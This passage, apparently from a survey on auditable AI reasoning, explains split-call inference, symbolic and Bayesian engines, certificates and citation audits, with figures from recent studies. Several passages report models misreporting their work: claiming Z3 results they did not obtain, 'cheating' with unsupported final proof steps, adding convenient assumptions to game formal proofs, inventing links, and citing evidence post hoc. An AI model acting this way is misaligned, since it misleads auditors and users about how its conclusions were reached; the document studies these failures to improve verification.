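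All of these mechanisms depend on recorded links. If the model had left item 3 out of the support for item 6, the police could withdraw both counts without affecting the causal conclusion. Research records also seem to contain few usable objections. When He and Liu sampled 60 claims from machine-readable research records, they found only three objections that the checker could use, although the collection listed 279 dead ends. They could not tell whether the researchers had failed to record objections or the encoding had lost them.

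### Whether fixed categories distort expert reasoning

Some of the experts who saw GroundWork worried that a fixed scheme would interfere with their work. The data analyst said that organising documents was also a way to understand them, and that handing this over meant losing some control. The attorney wanted the freedom to "play around with things". The experts also understood the categories differently. The immunologist matched Toulmin's parts directly to the arguments in scientific papers. The executive took "backing" to mean everything they already knew and "grounds" to mean a new stimulus, such as a conversation or a question. Two people could therefore each fill in the same form correctly, as they understood it, and produce different records.

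Vink and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that experts work in looser notes and sketches and use the formal graph only to coordinate with the model. They also suggest that the software build the graph gradually, so that experts still do the work they learn from. They think simple searches and summaries may not need such a structure. These proposals are sensible but not yet tested, and someone would still have to translate the loose notes into the graph.

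Chang and Chang answer a narrower form of the objection. Theorists disagree about how many parts an argument has, so they number each version of TRACE's scheme and can add a category in the next one. This helps when a category is missing, but the data analyst would lose the same chance to learn from the documents under any version.

### Inference inside the extraction

A further objection is that extracting evidence from a document already involves inference. Suppose the police file contains the sentence "Injury crashes fell to 28 following the new limit." A model might extract this as "The new limit cut injury crashes to 28" and label it evidence. The record would then contain a causal conclusion where an auditor expects a count, with an accurate page reference beside it.

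GroundWork uses further model checks to catch such errors. One compares each extracted piece of evidence with the surrounding text, and another confirms, modifies or rejects each extracted warrant. If the checks miss an error, the analyst can reject the item in the inquiry graph, while the corpus graph keeps the model's original extraction. The expert study did not measure how often the extraction was right.

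TRACE labels each part of an argument as stated by the source, supplied by the source when asked, or reconstructed by the evaluator. It calculates how much of the argument the evaluator reconstructed, giving more weight to the parts on which more depends. In the speed-limit record, item 4 would count as reconstructed if the system had originally given only the two counts and the claim. Chang and Chang use a language model to write the records while arguing that such models do not reason, and they consider the objection that this is circular. They reply that the format turns the model's output into proposals that other checks can test, and that researchers must measure how reliable those proposals are. This answer is fair in principle, but how convincing it is depends on measurements that they have not yet reported.

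The risk in Lara is that an English sentence may be paired with a formal statement that means something different. A person signs each pairing, and the checker does not test whether the meanings match. He and Liu state that their guarantees do not cover this. In their sample, 48 of the 60 claims came out as gaps, but some of these gaps may come from the encoding rather than from a lack of support in the research. A language model had encoded the claims, usually in a single pass, and human review was still pending. On a second pass over 18 claims, the model assigned the same claim type to only 14.

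He and Liu would prefer research agents to write Lara records as they work, rather than have someone reconstruct the argument from a finished paper. An agent that queries the police database can record the query and result directly, so there is no prose to misread. But the agent could still write a formal statement for item 6 that means only "crashes fell after the limit came down". The checker would mark that statement as justified, and the council would see that status beside the causal claim "The lower limit prevented crashes."

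## Building systems that conclude only from stated evidence

A language model can write its conclusion first and then fill in a record to match. The record will list evidence and inference separately, but the conclusion may depend on unlisted information from the model's parameters. To address this, some designers leave the conclusion to a separate model call that receives only the listed evidence, or to a conventional program. Others let the model use any method but require a certificate, an object that lets anyone check the answer without trusting its producer.

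### One call selects, another infers

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, split the work between several small models at DeepMind. Their system receives a question and a context, which is a numbered list of statements. One question asks how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and its context has three statements:

- Statement 1: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
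- Statement 2: airports have runways.
- Statement 3: more pathways usually mean less congestion in an area.

The system then works in rounds:

1. The selection model reads the question and the context and outputs the numbers of the statements to combine. Software looks up those numbers and copies the statements word for word, so the model cannot slip in a fact of its own.
2. The inference model sees only the selected statements and writes a new one that should follow from them. From statements 1 and 2, it writes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. It never sees the question, so it cannot steer towards a convenient answer.
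3. Software adds the new statement to the context.
4. A third model, the halter, reads the question and the new statement and outputs whether they are enough for an answer. If so, it receives the statement again with the answer choices but without the question, and picks the closest match. If not, the next round begins. After a fixed number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".

In the second round, the system combines its new statement with statement 3, concludes that more runways usually reduce congestion, and picks "increasing the number of runways". Because the selection model could have chosen other statements, the system follows several lines of reasoning at once. Another model scores each unfinished line, and the system keeps only the best few.

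Creswell and Shanahan also define what a valid record of this process is. A step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is the set of selected statements and i is the inference. A trace is a context C with a sequence of steps. It is connected if each statement q that a step k selects comes from the context or from an earlier step:

q ∈ C, or q = iⱼ for some j < k

A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. Copying statements by number ensures that the trace is connected, apart from occasional formatting errors. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge, however, that the inferences are not guaranteed to follow. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may write nonsense.

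Such a trace can be drawn as an entailment tree, with the starting facts as its leaves and the final conclusion as its root. (Statements entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are, though tests on everyday language use a looser standard.) EntailmentBank, a 2021 dataset, contains these trees for school science questions. EntailmentWriter, from the same researchers, is given a conclusion and builds a tree for it. Creswell and Shanahan found that on logic puzzles it often "cheated" by writing a last step that helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements above it.

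Their system answered 88.1% of the logic puzzles correctly, against 65.4% for a model of the same size that wrote a proof and an answer in one go. On science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, their system scored 72.9% and the other model 7.8%. Most of this gain came from the halter and the search. When the researchers added both to a model that wrote whole proofs without a separate selection step, it scored 76.2% on the same science questions, slightly more than their system. But that model made up facts in 40% of the problems, while their system did so in practically none.

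In another test, the researchers replaced the context with one from a different question. The split system, without its search, answered 9.4% of questions correctly. The model that wrote everything in one go answered 30% correctly, which must have come from parametric memory, clues in the question or luck. Splitting the calls therefore strengthened the link between answer and evidence more than it improved accuracy.

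If the council gave this system crash counts of 40 and 28, the inference model could properly write that crashes fell by 30%. To reach the causal claim, it would also need a rule about lower limits and crashes among its selected statements. If the context contained no such rule, the right answer would be "Unknown".

### What has replaced the split system

Newer designs use general-purpose models without special training and leave the formal checks to ordinary code. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), the model returns a list of claims in a single call, each with the numbers of the premises or earlier claims it rests on. Code then applies the connection requirement by checking that every cited item exists and that no claim depends on itself, directly or through other claims. If the output fails, the model gets one chance to repair it, and only 2 of 4,085 runs still failed after the repair. However,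 the model is given the question in the same call that produces the steps, so it can work backwards from an answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) also checks the premises and lets the model reason only from those that pass.

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) let the model see the question when it concludes, but withhold the agent's earlier reasoning. Their agent starts with a question and the titles of ten or twenty paragraphs, and can open up to six of them. As it reads, it updates lists of what it still needs to know and what it has concluded. Software separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. A fresh call to the same model then receives only the question and the stored sentences, and returns an answer and the sentences it relies on.

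One question asks who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. According to the paragraphs, Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister. In a demonstration, the agent read both facts but proposed a wrong answer. A fresh call to the model, given the same sentences, returned "Mary de Bohun". Reflexion, a rival method that retries a failed question with written feedback, named Humphrey's mother in all five attempts.

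Diehl and Lim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, scoring each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct one. Their method scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than an agent that answers as it reads. It beat Reflexion by 1.1 to 15.9 points, even though the experiment stopped Reflexion as soon as it had given the right answer. It also needed fewer than five model calls per question, compared with about twelve for Reflexion. Both models are small, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes for a fresh call to correct.

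An auditor knows which text the final call received. But the model can still draw on parametric memory, and it returns no steps between the sentences it cites and its answer, so the auditor has to work out the inference. Mistakes in the agent's choice of what to read can also affect the answer. If the agent opens only reports that favor lower speed limits, the model will receive a one-sided file in the final call and have no way to detect the omission.

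### An engine that draws the conclusions

ABDA-NL combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to symbols and always returns the same result for the same input. The language model translates between English and formal rules, and the engine alone determines which conclusions stand. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the system on *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit in which two men claimed the same baseball.

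The case file contains 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the engine builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, he normally did. A second rule, an undercutting defeater, blocks the first if his testimony was inconsistent. The engine applies the cautious procedure for Dung's graphs and lets users rank rules by strength. A rebutting attack fails if it is weaker than its target, while an undercutting attack always succeeds. In this case, the engine accepts that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball and rejects the conclusion that Popov possesses it. Users can suspend an assumption and see which conclusions would change.

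The council's dispute could start with two rules in the same notation:

```
crashes_fell    => limit_prevented_crashes   [r1]
traffic_changed => -r1                       [r2]
```

Rule r1 is the warrant, and r2 disables it if traffic on the road changed. Suppose the councillor types, "A bypass took a third of the cars off this road." The model has to turn this into a formal statement. If it adds `traffic_changed` as a fact, r2 applies and the engine stops accepting the claim that the limit prevented crashes. But the model might instead invent a symbol that no rule mentions, such as `bypass_opened`. Then r1 stays in force and the engine continues to accept the claim.

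Both translations are well formed. ABDA-NL's software rejects proposals with missing or conflicting symbols, and stops after three failed attempts, but it would accept either of these. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may differ in this way, with one reusing an existing statement and the other introducing a new one. A second model call checks for mismatches between the request and the translation, but its notes are only advisory. The user has to approve every change, and sees it in both English and symbols. The English version may not help much here, because it uses the model's own description of its new symbol, which could repeat the councillor's sentence exactly. The user's best clue would be that no conclusion changed.

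The engine guarantees that its verdicts follow from the facts, rules and strengths that people enter. People still have to trust the entries, including any that a model translated.

### Probabilities instead of rules

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Manuele Leonelli (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for decisions under uncertainty. In his Glassbox Framework, conclusions come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Given evidence about some variables, software calculates the probabilities of the rest.

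Leonelli illustrates the idea with an invented application for a state benefit. The network links eligibility to four conditions: employment status, income, residency and contribution record. It also links employment to income, because people without a job rarely have regular earnings. A language model reads the file and reports, with high confidence, that the applicant is unemployed and, with low confidence, that there are signs of regular income. Because these findings conflict, the system has the model reread the bank statements and similar papers. The model finds no income on the second reading, and the network returns an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible. An applicant who disagrees can dispute a single item, such as the contribution record.

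In this example, the network gives the four conditions probabilities of 91%, 83%, 97% and 88%. If the law requires all four, the probability of eligibility cannot exceed 83%, the probability of the least likely condition. The network must therefore either allow some applicants to qualify without meeting every condition or contain inconsistent invented figures. An auditor could find out which by looking at the probability table for eligibility. Leonelli wants people to be able to make this kind of check.

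Leonelli also recommends that a model's reading of a document enter the network as a likelihood ratio, never as fact. Suppose the network's probability that an unemployed applicant has regular income is 20%. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of income raises it to 43%, whereas treating the reading as fact would raise it to 100%. But nobody yet has a sound way to get such a ratio from a language model's output, as he concedes.

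Glassbox is a proposal, and Leonelli calls the translation from language into the network's variables its most uncertain part. If the model regularly misses phrases that indicate a condition, the calculations may be correct but the results systematically wrong. He warns that officials may trust such a result more than a bare answer from a language model because it comes with an orderly trace.

### Errors in translation

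Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into formal statements. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of work on one common logical language, reports that the field still lacks a unified definition of the task. A translation can fail because the engine cannot run it, or because it runs but means something different. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), like earlier work, measures these failures separately. An auditor will notice a translation that doesn't run, but can easily miss one that runs with the wrong meaning, because its answer looks like any other. *FOL-Proof* (2026) concludes that adding an engine only moves the risk of bad reasoning to the translation stage.

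Sometimes a sentence has no single correct translation. "All the roads did not become safer" may mean that none did or that some didn't. *FOL-Proof* describes a way to represent a sentence so that such choices can stay open until something settles them.

Translating a contract into logic can leave out assumptions that a lawyer would make when reading it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used real non-disclosure agreements to test whether a contract's text P entails a statement H. The strict test uses Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. P entails H if P and "not H" cannot both be true. One contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Strictly, this does not follow,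 because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

The researchers relabelled 400 examples by this standard and moved 71 from "entailed" to "neutral". They then compared three methods: a model answered directly, translated the text into formulas and reported what they implied, or translated the text and had Z3 determine the answer.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons over its own formulas | Leaves the answer to Z3 |
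|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model scored higher when it reasoned over its formulas than when the Z3 solver did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to assumptions missing from the formulas. The models often supplied these assumptions themselves and reported results as if they had run Z3, when its actual output was different. An auditor who read the formulas would not find the assumption on which the answer depended.

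Z3 also made fewer of the errors that matter most to an auditor. With Claude's formulas, it wrongly labeled neutral statements as entailed in 3.9% of cases, compared with 20.3% when Claude answered directly. This error rate fell by more than half for all five models. Some of the drop may come from programs that failed to run, since the published accuracies and errors don't account for 6 to 23% of the solver's cases. The correct labels are also open to dispute, because two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of examples.

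A successful proof doesn't guarantee that the translation was faithful. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines settings in which models define their own symbols and starting assumptions, with no reference translation for comparison. A model asked to prove that the lower limit prevented crashes could add "lower limits always prevent crashes" to its assumptions. An engine would accept the proof, and only someone who read the assumptions would notice the problem.

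### Certificates

In some fields, a program can supply a certificate that makes its answer easy to check. Suppose a program returns 4 as the greatest common divisor of 40 and 28, with −2 and 3 as the certificate. Anyone can confirm that 4 divides both numbers and that 40 × (−2) + 28 × 3 = 4. Any number that divides both 40 and 28 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. This check is valid however the program found the answer, even if its code has bugs.

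A certifying algorithm outputs each answer with evidence that the answer is correct. In 1997 George Necula described a related idea, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient's computer checks the proof with a small, trusted checker, so the recipient does not need to trust the programmer. *PCRLLM* (2025) extends the idea to a language model's reasoning by having the model write each step in a formal format, though its experiments cover only two-step problems.

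Two of ABDA-NL's developers, Bowers and Ludäscher, want AI systems in general to supply such objects. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, their workshop paper from December 2025, presents a framework called TAIR. In its main example, a sceptical user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude writes a program that tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, about 21,781, and answers "Yes". The user could rerun the program, but would have to trust its code. Claude then produces a Pratt certificate, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1975.

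The certificate relies on a pattern in remainders. Dividing the successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which then repeat. The cycle has six steps and includes every remainder from 1 to 6. This can't happen with a number that isn't prime. With 9, for example, a cycle that returns to 1 can never include 3 or 6, because both share a factor with 9, so it has at most six steps instead of eight. If the powers of some number a take N − 1 steps to return to a remainder of 1 when divided by N, then N must be prime.

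Nobody has to follow all 474,397,530 steps. The certificate consists of a = 46,305,020, called the witness, and the prime factors of N − 1:

474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

If a raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1, the length of the cycle divides N − 1. If the cycle were shorter than N − 1, its length would also divide (N − 1)/p for at least one of the primes p = 2, 3, 5 or 251, and that power of a would leave a remainder of 1 too. The checker therefore needs only five powers:

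| Power of a | Exponent | Remainder after division by N |
|---|---|---|
| N − 1 | 474,397,530 | 1 |
| (N − 1)/2 | 237,198,765 | 474,397,530 |
| (N − 1)/3 | 158,132,510 | 464,813,962 |
| (N − 1)/5 | 94,879,506 | 64,323,779 |
| (N − 1)/251 | 1,890,030 | 11,483,635 |

Only the first remainder is 1, so the cycle has its full length and 474,397,531 is prime. The checker must also confirm that the factors are prime and multiply to N − 1. For 251, dividing by the primes up to 13 is enough.

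A computer can find each power quickly by squaring a repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time, and multiplying together the results it needs. Computing all five powers takes fewer than 300 multiplications, while trying every divisor takes almost 22,000 divisions. The gap widens rapidly as numbers grow. For a 300-digit prime, each power would take at most about 2,000 multiplications, but trying every divisor would take around 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

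Whoever produces the certificate has to factor N − 1 and find a witness. Neither was hard for this number, since N − 1 has small factors and about 27% of the candidates would serve as a witness. For much larger numbers, factoring N − 1 may be practically impossible, but checking the factors would still be easy if someone supplied them.

The user next asked why a valid certificate shows that a number is prime. Claude explained this in prose, which could have contained a mistake, and then wrote the whole argument as a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small central program, can verify every step. Lean accepted this one, so the user can rely on the kernel instead of on Claude.

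Such strictness matters because language models make mistakes in formal steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 had to prove "A and B" from the premises "B if and only if A" and "B". It needed "if B then A", but cited a rule that gives "if A then B". The conclusion follows from the premises, but GPT-5.2's proof doesn't show this. The researchers' checker, which was designed to be lenient, let the error through.

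Even a strict checker verifies only the statement it is given. In Bowers and Ludäscher's paper, a table heading meant to question whether 474,397,531 is prime drops the first digit, leaving 74,397,531, which is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime. The certificate for 474,397,531 would still pass every check, and a reader would have to notice that it was for a different number.

### The same approach in a lawsuit

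Bowers and Ludäscher also apply their framework to *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. Deborah Laufer sued a hotel because its online booking system did not comply with US disability law, although she never intended to stay there. The US Supreme Court had to consider whether she had standing, the right to bring such a case. The AI system turned 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph with 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 links of support. In one exchange, the hotel argues that missing information is not an injury unless it has further consequences, and Laufer replies that discrimination is an injury in itself.

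The user asked for code to verify the graph. The resulting script confirms that each of the 92 links joins two arguments that exist in the file. It cannot show that any brief contains the arguments, that the system summarised them correctly, or that one attacks another, so a graph of 40 invented arguments would pass.

The script also prints "Temporal consistency verified" whatever the graph contains, because it looks up which brief each argument came from but never uses the result. Its list of briefs wrongly puts the one from the organisations supporting Laufer before her own, although they filed theirs a week later. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to examine the code and decide whether to trust the check, so they may have left these faults in on purpose. A user who saw only the printed messages would have been misled.

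When asked which arguments survive all attacks, the system named the most heavily attacked one and listed the main disputes, but did not answer the question. It also reported 19 arguments against standing and 21 in favour, which it cited as a sign of "a genuinely close case". These totals only count the arguments it extracted from each side's briefs (11 and 8 for the hotel, 10 and 11 for Laufer). Splitting one of the hotel's arguments into three would have made the totals equal without changing the law or the facts.

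An established engine could compute which arguments survive, but a lawyer would still have to compare the graph with the briefs. That might take nearly as long as drawing the graph from scratch, which would remove most of the advantage that makes Pratt certificates attractive. TAIR's planned workflow includes expert review and a model that looks for unanswered critical questions from Walton's lists. Bowers and Ludäscher have yet to implement and evaluate it.

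### Effects on the answers

A justification can be easier to check without the answer being better. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent called ProClaim. The agent decides whether the scientific literature supports or refutes a claim, such as that one protein activates another. It searches for papers, and a smaller model extracts relevant facts from them. Software stores each fact in a file outside the main model's running text, with its source and a label (support, refute or neutral). The agent consults this file before searching again, which is what the researchers mean by "recursive". A separate program scores whether the agent has enough evidence to stop.

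In a test on 718 claims from expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73% of the claims. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex each agreed on 68%. Codex did better than ProClaim on one set of claims about proteins (86% against 80%), and Claude Code did better on a set about gene regulation (82% against 72%). ProClaim's largest lead was in nuclear physics, where it scored 52%. The other two scored about 20% there, mostly because they answered "uncertain".

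To measure what the stored facts contribute, Ai and colleagues gave the same model different forms of the papers ProClaim had found for 200 claims. The model agreed with the databases on 77% of claims when it read the extracted facts, 70% with full texts and 65% with abstracts. They also tested an agent that did its own searches and kept the papers in its context. It agreed on 60% of the same claims, or 63% when it also received extracted facts, compared with 77% for ProClaim.

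However, these scores count "uncertain" as a failure, and the versions differed greatly in how often they gave that answer. If we exclude the "uncertain" answers, the published rates imply that the model was right about 85% of the time with either facts or abstracts. ProClaim was right on about 86% of the claims it decided, and the agent without a stored file on about 91%, though that agent may have decided only the easier claims. The stored facts clearly led the system to decide more claims, but these figures don't show that its answers became more reliable. A council that prefers "uncertain" to a wrong answer might choose the agent without a stored file.

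Like other extracted evidence, the stored facts already contain some inference. In this case, it is in the "support" and "refute" labels, which the main model reads along with the facts. To learn why ProClaim reached a verdict, an auditor would have to check both the facts and the labels against the papers.

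## Checking that the evidence exists and says what is claimed

An auditor comparing a justification with its sources has five things to check. The quick checks should come first, because failing one often makes the slower ones pointless. Each example below would pass the checks listed before its own.

| Check | A failure in the speed-limit case |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The system cites a police report that nobody wrote |
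| Is the location right? | The report is real, but the system cites page 12, on parking, for a count on page 4 |
| Does the passage support the statement? | The system cites the count on page 4 for "the lower limit prevented crashes" |
| Is the passage needed? | The system cites page 4 for the count of 28, and also a council newsletter that copied it |
| Is anything important missing? | The system cites both police counts, but leaves out the similar roads where crashes also fell |

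The newsletter is the mildest of these faults, though it could make one police count look like two independent ones.

### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web links that ten AI systems had cited in answers to research questions. When a link didn't open, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They treated links with an archived copy as having once worked and counted the rest as invented. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The archive misses some pages, so a few of these links may have been real.

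Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models that ran a simpler search. Together the two agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, so these figures don't show that deep research agents in general invent more links.

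Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own citations. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors or charge for access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already been flagged.

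A reference to a real source can still contain invented details. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents, describes a report in which OpenAI's agent summarised a paper correctly but credited it to Kulkarni, who was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite. The name may have come from the model's training data.

### The right answer from the wrong table

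In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can correctly locate the evidence for their answers in a document. They asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged 40.6 pages each. For each answer, a model had to give the page and coordinates of a box around every paragraph, table or figure it relied on.

A model gets credit for a question only if an AI judge rates its answer at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence also passes. The boxes it gives as evidence must either match at least 60% of the necessary items or contain material that the judge rates at least 4 out of 5 as support for the answer. A model can therefore earn credit with a passage that the researchers had not listed.

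Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, earning credit on 76.0% of questions, while GPT-5.4 earned it on 59.0%. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* contrasts the latter figure with the 87.1 that GPT-5.4 scored for its answers alone. The contrast is real, but 87.1 is an average mark out of 100 and 59.0 is a share of questions, so the difference between them doesn't show how often a right answer came with wrong evidence.

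In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked what a contractor would charge per hour for two roles in each of five optional renewal years. It gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead. But it cited a different price table in the same contract, where the first-year rate was $145. An auditor who checked that citation would probably have concluded that the answer was wrong.

The strongest open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, earned credit on only 22.5% of questions. Part of the problem was having to give coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) put 719 of the questions to six smaller open models and asked them to quote their evidence word for word instead. Software then matched each quotation to the most similar block of the document. The models located 26 to 47% of the necessary evidence this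 way, compared with at most 8% using coordinates. The share of correct answers with wrong evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, which is still high.

Quotations also help auditors, who can search a document for the exact words. They should do this before relying on software like the program in this experiment, which assigns every quotation to some block and so would give even an invented quotation a real and plausible location.

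### Citation precision and citation recall

Once the auditor has the right passage, they check whether it supports the statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced a standard for this, "attributable to identified sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement meets it if an ordinary reader would agree with it after adding "According to this source" to the front. For example, "According to the police file, there were 28 injury crashes" passes, but "According to the police file, the lower limit prevented crashes" does not.

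Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this standard to define two measures for a whole answer:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Both measures are needed because an answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole statement but the statement's citations together do. Precision is (F + P)/N, where F is the number of citations that give full support, P is the number of partially supporting citations that meet this condition, and N is the total number of citations.

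Take an invented answer with five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Police recorded 40 injury crashes in the year before the change. | Police file, page 3 | Full |
| They recorded 28 in the year after. | Police file, page 4 | Full |
| The limit came down in March, and 61% of residents approve. | Council minutes | Partial |
| | Residents' survey | Partial |
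| The lower limit cut crashes by 30%. | Police file, pages 3 and 4 | Partial |
| | Sign maker's brochure | None |
| Drivers have also slowed down. | No citation | |

The citations fully support the first three statements, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. The minutes and the survey each support half of the statement about March and the residents, so both count. The police file confirms that crashes fell by 30% but not why, and the brochure doesn't establish why either, so neither counts. Four of the six citations therefore count, and precision is 4/6, or 67%.

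Both measures treat all statements alike. The council cares most about whether the lower limit cut crashes, and the system's statement about that is unsupported. If the system added five more police counts with correct page numbers, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 82%, but the statement about crashes would be no better supported. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The reply cites sources for the book's title and for its being a novel, but none for the answer, three months.

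In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge how four AI search engines answered 1,450 queries each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected that some engines copied heavily from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but often made the answers less relevant.

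### What a 2026 audit found

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited more systems but used fewer questions, and it used software instead of human judges. Research agents based on 14 models wrote reports on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. An AI judge then checked whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

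| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

On these figures, about half of the pages GPT-5.4 links to don't support the sentence that cites them. A reader who clicks on a few links may well miss this, because the pages load and are on the right topic.

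The true rate of support may be somewhat higher. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the model may have meant the link only for the last sentence. When the judge is uncertain, it also counts the page as not supporting the sentence. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

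More searching made the citations less reliable. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations with factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. They think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed statements, which are harder to support.

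To correct such errors, developers need to know where they arose. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies systems in which one agent plans the work, others search and write short notes, and a writer agent combines the notes into a report. People compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and a list of the web addresses that the agents verified. If the report gives 82 crashes but the note gives 28, the writer made the mistake, whereas if the note also gives 82, the mistake was made earlier. The agents also number the sources separately in each note, so source 3 in one note may be different from source 3 in another. A writer that copies the number without the source would produce a wrong citation even if both notes were correct.

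### Removing evidence piece by piece

A passage may support a statement without being necessary for it. To find the necessary evidence for each CiteVQA question, Ma and colleagues used three tests:

1. A model receives only the pieces of evidence collected for the question. If it can't answer correctly, the researchers discard the question.
2. A model tries to answer without any documents. If it succeeds, the answer is common knowledge, and they discard the question.
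3. Software hides one piece of evidence at a time and asks the question again. If the model now fails, the hidden piece was necessary.

(The Decoder's article describes removing whole documents. The paper describes hiding single items on a page, such as a paragraph or a table.)

An auditor can apply the same test to a justification by crossing out one citation at a time and asking whether the claim still has enough support. If the council wants to know by how much crashes fell, the count of 40 is necessary, because without it there is nothing to compare with 28.

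The method can fail when evidence is duplicated. Suppose the police file and the newsletter both give the count of 28. If the auditor crosses out either one, the other still supplies the number, so neither appears necessary, although the answer needs at least one of them. Crossing out both would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the amount of evidence. CiteVQA questions have up to ten pieces of evidence, and ten pieces can be removed in 1,023 combinations.

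### Evidence that supports an answer and evidence the model used

Removing evidence in this way shows which evidence is needed to answer a question, but not which evidence the audited system relied on, because Ma and colleagues ran the tests before any of the 20 models had answered. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also affected what the model wrote.

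Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it isn't faithful if the model got the answer from its training and searched the documents only for something that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and a reader can't detect it from the reply alone.

Some systems add citations only after writing the answer, so the citations cannot have influenced it, though they may still be correct. In the experiment with word-for-word quotations, the software also searched each document using just the question and the model's answer. For three of the six models, this search found more of the necessary evidence than the model had quoted, and for the other three it found nearly as much. A search can therefore find good evidence for an answer without information about which passages the model used.

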